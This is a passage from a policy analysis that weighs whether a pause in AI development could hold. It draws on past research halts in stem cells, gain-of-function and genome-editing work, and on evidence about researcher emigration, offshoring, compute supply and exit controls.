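The new policy prohibits federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Research that might meet the definition can still receive funding after a review that includes an independent body. The policy covers any biological agent that could produce certain harmful outcomes, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding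 for up to five years. Agencies had until November to issue detailed guidance.

The policy is meant to block some of the ways work could continue unseen. Institutions that take federal money must also monitor some research that the government does not fund. Federal money cannot support life sciences research involving countries, institutions or people "of concern". Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy but notes that it does not restrict purely computational research unless one of these is involved. A foreign laboratory that takes no American money is not bound by the policy.

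### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated them in 1998, by a method that destroys the embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. The policy lasted until March 2009.

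The policy restricted federal funding and was not a full moratorium. Scientists could still study newer cell lines with private or state money, and the policy did not bind other countries. But a laboratory that also received federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate spaces with separate equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work in the field because of such burdens, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

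*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how far American research fell behind. It compared 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. The study counted how often American and foreign researchers cited each group of papers in later years. If the American share of citations fell for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause.

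| Period | American stem cell research, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | about 51% lower |
| 2002–03 | about 59% lower |
| 2004–07 | about 29% lower |

By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The fall in 2001 began too early for the August announcement to explain most of it, because a project usually takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election had already discouraged researchers. Some researchers might similarly change their plans in anticipation of an AI pause.

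Over the whole period, research fell by about 33% at the 25 leading American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities recovered fastest, and almost fully after 2003, partly because they could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

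A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. It counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Scientists in the United States contributed 34% of them, compared with 29% of papers on other stem cells and 34% of papers on RNA interference.

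The two results are compatible. Researchers published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the cells were isolated, so most of the decade's total came after the American recovery had begun. Furman and colleagues' result also depends on the field used for comparison. When they used research on other stem cells instead of RNA interference, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They prefer RNA interference because scientists could easily switch from embryonic to other stem cells, which would make research on those cells a poor guide to what would have happened without the policy.

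Restrictions had a larger effect in countries with stricter rules. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as constrained, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy. Most of them banned at least some of the research by law. Together, the ten produced 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Countries with flexible policies, such as Britain, China, Israel and Singapore, produced 43% of papers on other stem cells and 54% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Cultural attitudes may explain part of this difference, but it suggests that a legal ban holds back research much more than losing one source of funding does.

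Some of the American work also moved abroad through collaboration. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. Americans worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two other fields. Researchers could leave the restricted part of a project to a foreign laboratory without changing jobs.

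The American policy also encouraged competitors. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working in regenerative medicine said that American reluctance gave their countries a real chance to make a difference. A pause by a leading AI developer could similarly encourage its competitors or their investors, even if they learned nothing new about its methods.

### Job offers to stem cell scientists

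An early worry was that researchers would move abroad. In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain. He made the decision before Bush announced the policy and gave political uncertainty as a main reason.

Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, tried to find out how many others might follow by surveying stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes in the autumn of 2005, and biomedical researchers in less controversial fields a few months later. He received 365 usable answers from the first group and 1,029 from the second. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others.

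Levine also asked about job offers in the previous 12 months. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts to have received an offer and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to his article, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). An estimated 12% had offers from both the United States and another country.

These figures measure demand for stem cell scientists, not how many moved. A promising new field would attract job offers even without restrictions. Only 35% of the stem cell scientists Levine contacted gave usable answers, and those who were thinking of leaving may have been more likely to reply.

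Differences between American states provide better evidence that policy mattered. Some states restricted research on embryos or cloning, while others supported stem cell research. After Levine allowed for factors that affected all biomedical researchers in a state, such as low salaries, heads of stem cell laboratories in restrictive states scored 1.1 points higher than expected on a ten-point scale of how likely they were to leave.

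Several states used the federal limits on stem cell funding to recruit scientists. In November 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Lawsuits delayed the first grants until April 2006, but in Levine's survey in autumn 2005, nearly 34% of job offers to stem cell scientists were already for posts in California, compared with 11% of offers to other biomedical researchers. New Jersey was considering spending $380 million on buildings and grants. Stem cell scientists outside the state rated their interest in working there at 3.0 out of 10 without the plan and 6.9 with it.

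When Levine asked laboratory heads what would matter most in a move, 37% chose the strength of the network of collaborators, compared with 15% who chose state funding. A place that loses a few leading scientists may therefore find it harder to keep or replace the rest. This fits the way AI researchers have moved between companies in groups.

Publication records show that among stem cell researchers working with human embryos who moved to another city, the proportion going to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell back to about 7%. The proportion going abroad also rose in 2003, but the increase was brief and not statistically significant. There was no exodus abroad, perhaps because scientists could find support in another state.

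Foreign countries also recruited stem cell scientists, with mixed success. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules made a country more attractive to these scientists, but that China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

In Levine's figures, stem cell scientists were about 1.6 times as likely as other researchers to expect to leave. If a pause raised departures from an AI developer by the same proportion, the group of 200 key researchers in the earlier example would lose roughly 18 to 34 people in six months instead of 11 to 21. This estimate could be too low, because a stem cell scientist usually had to move house to escape a restriction, whereas an AI researcher in San Francisco may only have to change employers. It could be too high, because most stem cell scientists opposed the limits, while many AI researchers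 say they want a slowdown.

### Heritable genome editing

The gene-editing method CRISPR, which spread rapidly after 2012, made it much easier to alter the DNA of a human embryo. If the embryo develops into a child, that child can pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015 scientists from several countries, including the United States, Britain and China, met in Washington to discuss this prospect. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to create such children until the method was safe and society broadly agreed on its use, but that laboratory research could continue. Their statement had no end date and was not binding, though many countries already had laws against the practice.

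In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had trained at two American universities, and the technique was widely available. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did, but the penalties were weak. He had gone on leave from his university, raised money himself and, according to Chinese investigators, used forged ethics documents.

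He Jiankui told several American scientists about his plans to create gene-edited babies, and at least one knew about the pregnancy months before the announcement. Some tried to dissuade him, but none raised the alarm in public. A scientific community may therefore fail to enforce a norm even when some of its members know that someone is breaking it.

In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. His project produced three children, and no other scientist is known to have produced any from gene-edited embryos. The consensus against doing so seems to have stopped most people who could have tried, but one determined team was enough to defeat its purpose.

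Commercial interest may put the moratorium under more pressure. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing. It was reportedly considering countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, though it said it would not attempt a pregnancy until it had shown that the method was safe.

### What AI has in common with these cases

The following table compares the halts on features that could affect whether people comply.

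| Halt | Length | What it covered | Equipment needed | Commercial reward | Scientists' belief in the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Two kinds of experiment | Ordinary laboratory | Distant in 1974, large by 1978 | Widely shared at first |
| H5N1 influenza | 1 year | A few experiments on one virus | High-security laboratory | Small | Divided |
| US gain-of-function funding | 3 years | Federal money for certain work on three groups of viruses | High-security laboratory | Small | Divided |
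| US stem cell funding | 7½ years | Federal money for newer cell lines | Ordinary laboratory, kept separate | Large but distant | Few scientists shared the moral objection |
| Heritable genome editing | Since 2015 | Creating children, not laboratory research | Ordinary laboratory and a fertility clinic | Uncertain | Widely shared |

The five cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of any one feature. If some breaches were never discovered, compliance was also worse than it appears. Some of the differences between the cases are still informative for AI.

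The most successful halts were short and narrow. In 1974 and 2012, scientists stopped a few experiments for a limited time and could do related work while they waited. AI developers' pauses in 2026 were similar, lasting days or weeks and letting much research continue. A longer or broader pause would be harder to sustain. Stem cell scientists had years to find other funding, and American research was recovering within three years of Bush's announcement.

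A pause that is short by the standards of biology may be long for AI. Seven months was brief for Berg's colleagues, whose experiments could take years, but DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it.

Work that needs expensive equipment is harder to continue in secret. High-security virus laboratories are expensive and few, so governments know where most of them are. The same is true of the huge data centres used for the largest AI training runs. A team editing embryos is harder to find, and so are small experiments on new training methods.

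AI differs most from these cases in its commercial reward. The scientists who observed the 1974 moratorium risked losing credit for a discovery, while a paused AI company could also lose customers and investors. The closest parallel is the race for insulin, but AI developers are competing for far more money than the insulin teams were.

Many AI researchers believe their work is dangerous, as most molecular biologists did in 1974, but they disagree more than the biologists did about what to do. Berg's colleagues ran their own laboratories and could stop an experiment themselves. An AI researcher who wants to stop must persuade an employer or resign, and the employer can hire someone else. But only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so an agreement among their leaders could cover most of that work, as the 1974 letter did.

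Finally, governments have less financial power over AI than over biology. American biologists depend heavily on federal grants, which is why the funding limits affected so many of them. The leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government that wanted to pause their work would probably need a legal ban.

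## Whether AI researchers would leave a country that slows development

Critics of AI laws often warn that if one country banned some AI development, the work would move to another. Researchers could emigrate and join foreign developers. Companies could keep their staff and do the work in offices abroad. Students and young researchers who would have come to the country might go elsewhere.

Each kind of movement would affect a lead differently. An emigrant can take the leader's methods to a follower, which raises the leak rate. A company that moves work to its own foreign office keeps its know-how but escapes the pause. Newcomers who go elsewhere have no secrets to share, but they strengthen a foreign follower's own research. In the earlier model, if these newcomers raised the self-reliant follower's pace from 70% to 80% of the leader's, the follower would catch up about three weeks sooner.

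### Inventors, scientists and taxes

Few stem cell scientists went abroad when the United States restricted their funding. Most other good evidence on how readily such people move is about their response to taxes.

*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) used patents to track inventors in eight rich countries between 1977 and 2000. It focused on "superstars", the top 1% of inventors by how many patents they had and how often later patents cited them. Superstars usually pay the top rate of income tax, while inventors ranked somewhat lower often don't. Comparing the two groups in the same country and year separated the effect of the top rate from changes that affected both, such as a recession.

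When the share of income that superstar inventors keep after tax rose by 1%, the number of foreign superstars in a country rose by about 1% (an elasticity of about 1), or somewhat less with other comparison groups. The number of native superstars rose by only about 0.03%. Suppose a country with 1,000 foreign and 1,000 native superstars raises its top tax rate from 40% to 46%, so that they keep 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, which is 10% less. The country would end up with about 100 fewer foreigners and three fewer natives. Some of the missing foreigners would have left and others would never have come.

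The American tax reform of 1986, which cut the top rate from 50% to 28%, had a similar effect. Annual growth in the number of foreign superstar inventors in the United States rose from 6.8% before the reform to 16.4% after it. Growth among foreign inventors in the top 10–25% hardly changed. Inventors were also less sensitive to a country's tax rate if their company did much of its research there.

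The difference in mobility between natives and foreigners matters for American AI. The Economist looked at researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. Among those at American institutions, about 35% had a first degree from China and about as many had one from the United States. If AI researchers behave like inventors, most of those in America belong to the more mobile group, foreigners.

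Moving within a country is easier because nobody needs a visa. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) studied scientists in the top 5% for number of patents who moved between American states from 1977 to 2010. For each pair of states, it compared changes in the tax gap with changes in the number of scientists moving, so that lasting attractions such as Silicon Valley did not distort the result. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the net flow of scientists towards it eventually rose by 1.8%.

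Few scientists move in any one year, so even a large percentage change in moves involves few people. Moretti and Wilson estimate that New York gained about three star scientists a year by cutting its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006. After ten years, this would have increased the number of star scientists in the state by 2.6%. Academic scientists did not respond to personal taxes, perhaps because they cared more about colleagues and prestige.

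### Why a ban differs from a tax

A ban could drive out researchers who would put up with almost any tax, because an employer can make up for a tax with higher pay but can't make banned work legal. However, a ban on large training runs would still let researchers do other work at full pay, and many of them say they want a slowdown. A short ban would also give them less reason to leave, since someone who needs four months to get a visa, move and settle into a new job gains little by escaping a six-month pause.

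The tax results can't be scaled up to predict the effect of a ban. Suppose a ban is like a 100% tax. If each 1% fall in income drives out 0.03% of native inventors, losing all income drives out 3%. But economists usually write an elasticity as an exponent, so that the number of inventors is proportional to after-tax income raised to the power 0.03. Under that formula, everyone leaves when income is zero. The two versions give almost the same answer for the tax changes that Akcigit and colleagues studied, so their data can't show which is right for a ban.

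### Companies that hire abroad

Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied what American multinationals did when they couldn't get H-1B visas, which let companies employ skilled foreigners in the United States for three years, renewable once. The government cut the annual limit on new visas in 2004, which affected some firms much more than others. In several later years, firms applied for more visas than were available and the government held a lottery, so some firms lost more applicants than others by chance. Glennon tested the effects of the cut and the lotteries separately, and found in both cases that firms short of visas hired more people abroad.

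For each visa the government refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people at its foreign offices. The firms with the most international operations hired 0.9, so they replaced nearly every worker they could not bring in. Most of this hiring was in China, India and Canada, and research-intensive jobs were the most affected.

Large AI developers would probably respond as the most international firms did to the visa limits, since several already have research offices abroad. Google could move work on Gemini from California to London without opening a new laboratory. But the visa limits only restricted who could work in the United States, while a law that paused AI development could also cover an American company's foreign offices. To escape it, the company might have to move its headquarters and perhaps give up its American customers, which is a much bigger step than hiring abroad.

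### Where AI researchers train and work

The best available data on leading AI researchers come from samples of NeurIPS authors. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, analysed the 2019 and 2022 meetings, and The Economist applied its method to almost 4,000 authors from 2025.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Authors working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
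| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | nearly half | about half |
| Share of those graduates who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The figures probably understate America's position at the frontier, because Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work at companies that publish little. The ranking also depends on who is counted. China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to the data company Digital Science, but 47% of them are students. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), which counts a more selective group of authors and inventors, still puts the United States first.

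Researchers who have settled in the United States rarely leave. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 authors from the 2019 meeting who had a first degree from China and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in America stayed for at least five years.

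If the 13 departures were spread evenly over the six years, about 2.3% of the group left each year. At that rate, a group of 200 key researchers would lose about two people to foreign institutions in six months, compared with the earlier estimate of 11 to 21 ordinary departures from a leading AI company. Rivals in the same city are therefore a much greater threat than emigration to a company that pauses alone. Emigration would matter more in a national pause, because those rivals would have to stop too.

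The 87 may include some people who left the country, because Sheehan and Zhuang classified institutions by the location of their headquarters. They would count someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing as having stayed with an American institution. A small number of departures can have a large effect. One of the ten who went to Chinese institutions was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. But China can build strong models without returnees. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 had a degree from outside China, according to The Economist.

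Among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This is compatible with the low departure rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's group because the 28% comes from a new sample of authors and includes people who went home straight after graduating, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already working or studying in America in 2019.

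The United States has seen a much larger change in how many AI researchers arrive than in how many established ones leave. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. Arrivals still exceeded departures, Fortune (2026) reported. American AI development was advancing quickly during this period, so researchers can't have been staying away to avoid a slowdown. More likely causes include uncertainty about visas, cuts to research funding, suspicion of Chinese researchers, and better jobs in China. A pause could make the country even less attractive, but a student who chooses Beijing over Stanford in the first month of a pause will need years of training before they can do much to help Chinese developers catch up.

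Surveys can easily exaggerate how many people will leave. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* asked its readers about leaving the United States, and about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers there said they were considering it, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. People who were worried about their jobs probably had more reason to answer. Considering a move also requires no commitment, as Ball and Gerber's survey of Russian weapons scientists showed.

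### Past warnings of flight

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so nobody could test the warning. Moving would have achieved little, because the bill covered companies that did business in California wherever their offices were.

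A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in several EU countries, including Ireland and France, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign but also stayed in Europe. The effect on products was clearer. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from European users because of uncertainty about the rules.

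Abiri (2025) goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. That may be true of rules on how to build a product, such as the car emission standards Abiri mentions, but it is less plausible for a rule against building the product at all.

These cases suggest that lawmakers should discount threats to leave, but they are weak evidence about a pause, because none of the laws stopped anyone from training a model. The threats may also have helped to soften the laws. SB 53, for instance, left out the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

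When a government bans an activity outright, the work can move abroad quickly. In the spring of 2021 China cracked down on Bitcoin mining, in which specialised computers compete to earn new units of the currency. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% in May to nothing in July. Over the summer America's share roughly doubled, to 35%. By September China's share was back above 20%, apparently because some miners had started again in secret. Miners mainly need cheap electricity and machines, which they can ship, whereas an AI laboratory would also have to move its researchers or manage without them.

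### What ties researchers to a place

Higher pay is one reason to stay in the United States. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, according to Epoch AI. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower prices. China's Qiming Plan, a government programme to attract scientists, offers more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. A pause might narrow the gap if American companies paid less for skills they could not fully use.

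Researchers also stay where they are to be near colleagues. AI World found that research at NeurIPS in 2025 was concentrated in Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco, so someone who wants to work near many other leading researchers has few places to choose from. But Chinese-born researchers who had recently returned to China told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed drawbacks such as long hours.

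Visa rules can keep foreign researchers in a country or force them to leave. An H-1B worker needs an employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States, which makes it risky to resign. If a company dismisses such a worker during a pause, they usually have 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. A researcher who would have waited out the pause might then have to go home and look for similar work there. A government could prevent this by letting researchers who lose their jobs in a pause stay until it ends.

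Measures to stop leaks can also drive researchers away. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers in the United States who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the government. The Justice Department had charged several Chinese researchers in a campaign against espionage, and many of the cases collapsed. If a pause brought closer vetting of foreign staff, the vetting might drive out some of the people the country wanted to keep.

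### Whether the destination has enough compute

Researchers who know how to carry out very large training runs need data centres that can handle them. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The count is only a rough guide to where these researchers could work, because it gives small sites the same weight as large ones.

At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra. If they had been H100s, they would have made up about 0.6% of the total, so a country with 1% of the world's AI computing power could in principle train such a model. In practice it would need considerably more, because newer GPUs are several times as powerful as an H100, customers are already using most existing chips, and a developer uses more compute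 for experiments than for its final training run.

A country that researchers moved to could build new data centres, but a large one usually takes a year or more, and a short pause would be over by then. The country would also need chips. TSMC makes almost all the leading ones in Taiwan, and the United States already controls where Nvidia may sell its best products. A government that paused AI development could use such controls to stop emigrants from resuming the banned work elsewhere.

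Researchers who emigrated would not necessarily need chips nearby. A researcher in Toronto can run a training job on a cluster in Texas, and a ban that covered only American companies might allow this if the researcher worked for a Canadian one. A ban on using American data centres for large training runs would stop it, whatever the user's nationality. Such a ban would not prevent smaller experiments abroad, because almost any country has enough chips for those.

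China has the researchers to make good use of new arrivals, but by the IFP estimate described earlier, its leading laboratories have about a sixteenth as much compute as American ones. Many researchers would find it easier to move to Britain or Canada, but both have much less compute than the United States. For now, no other country could give researchers the compute they would lose by leaving the United States.

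### Stopping people from leaving

A government might try to stop its researchers from leaving. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

The case of Manus, which makes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), went further. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* presents Manus, along with DeepSeek, as the work of people who never left China, but the company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry began reviewing whether the deal broke the country's export rules. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred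 two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April the government ordered the companies to undo the deal. These actions may stop some founders from moving a successful company abroad, but they also give others a reason to leave before they have built anything valuable.

Strict exit controls work while they last, but the Soviet ones did not make inventors want to stay. Soviet inventors could hardly emigrate before 1991, and Akcigit and colleagues found no Russian citizens among the inventors working in the Western countries they examined. Once people could leave, the best inventors of Russian origin were about as sensitive to taxes when choosing a country as other top foreign inventors.

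Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket expert in California, lost his US security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties and decided to go home. The American government kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He returned to China in 1955 and led the development of its first missiles, using general skills in engineering and organisation that had outlasted whatever secrets he knew.

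Exit bans also violate the widely recognised right to leave any country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified, protects this right. The treaty allows exceptions that are necessary for national security, but a government would struggle to justify confining thousands of people who had committed no crime. American courts also protect foreign travel. In 1964 the Supreme Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of communist organisations, although in 1981 it let the government revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents.

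A less severe option is to restrict what people do abroad. Since October 2022 American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar rule for AI would let a researcher move to Beijing but not help train a large model there. The rule would be hard to enforce against someone who never planned to return, and it would no longer apply to a foreigner who left the United States and gave up permanent residence.

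### When several countries pause

Researchers and companies have less reason to move if the countries they would move to are pausing too. Suppose a country pauses alone and 100 researchers leave, 50 for Britain, 30 for Canada and 20 for China. If Britain and Canada join the pause, the 80 people who would have gone there must choose between China and staying at home. If a quarter of them choose China, the number of emigrants falls from 100 to 40, but the number going to China doubles to 40.

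A joint pause can therefore reduce emigration while increasing the reward for any country that stays out. That country could also attract companies looking to open a new office, and researchers from every member country. Its ability to use them would depend on its supply of chips. An agreement that included both the United States and China would cover most of the compute and leading researchers, so the remaining destinations would have little to offer anyone who wanted to train the largest models. The members could also protect the pause by refusing to sell chips to a country that tried to take over the paused work, without stopping their own researchers from leaving.
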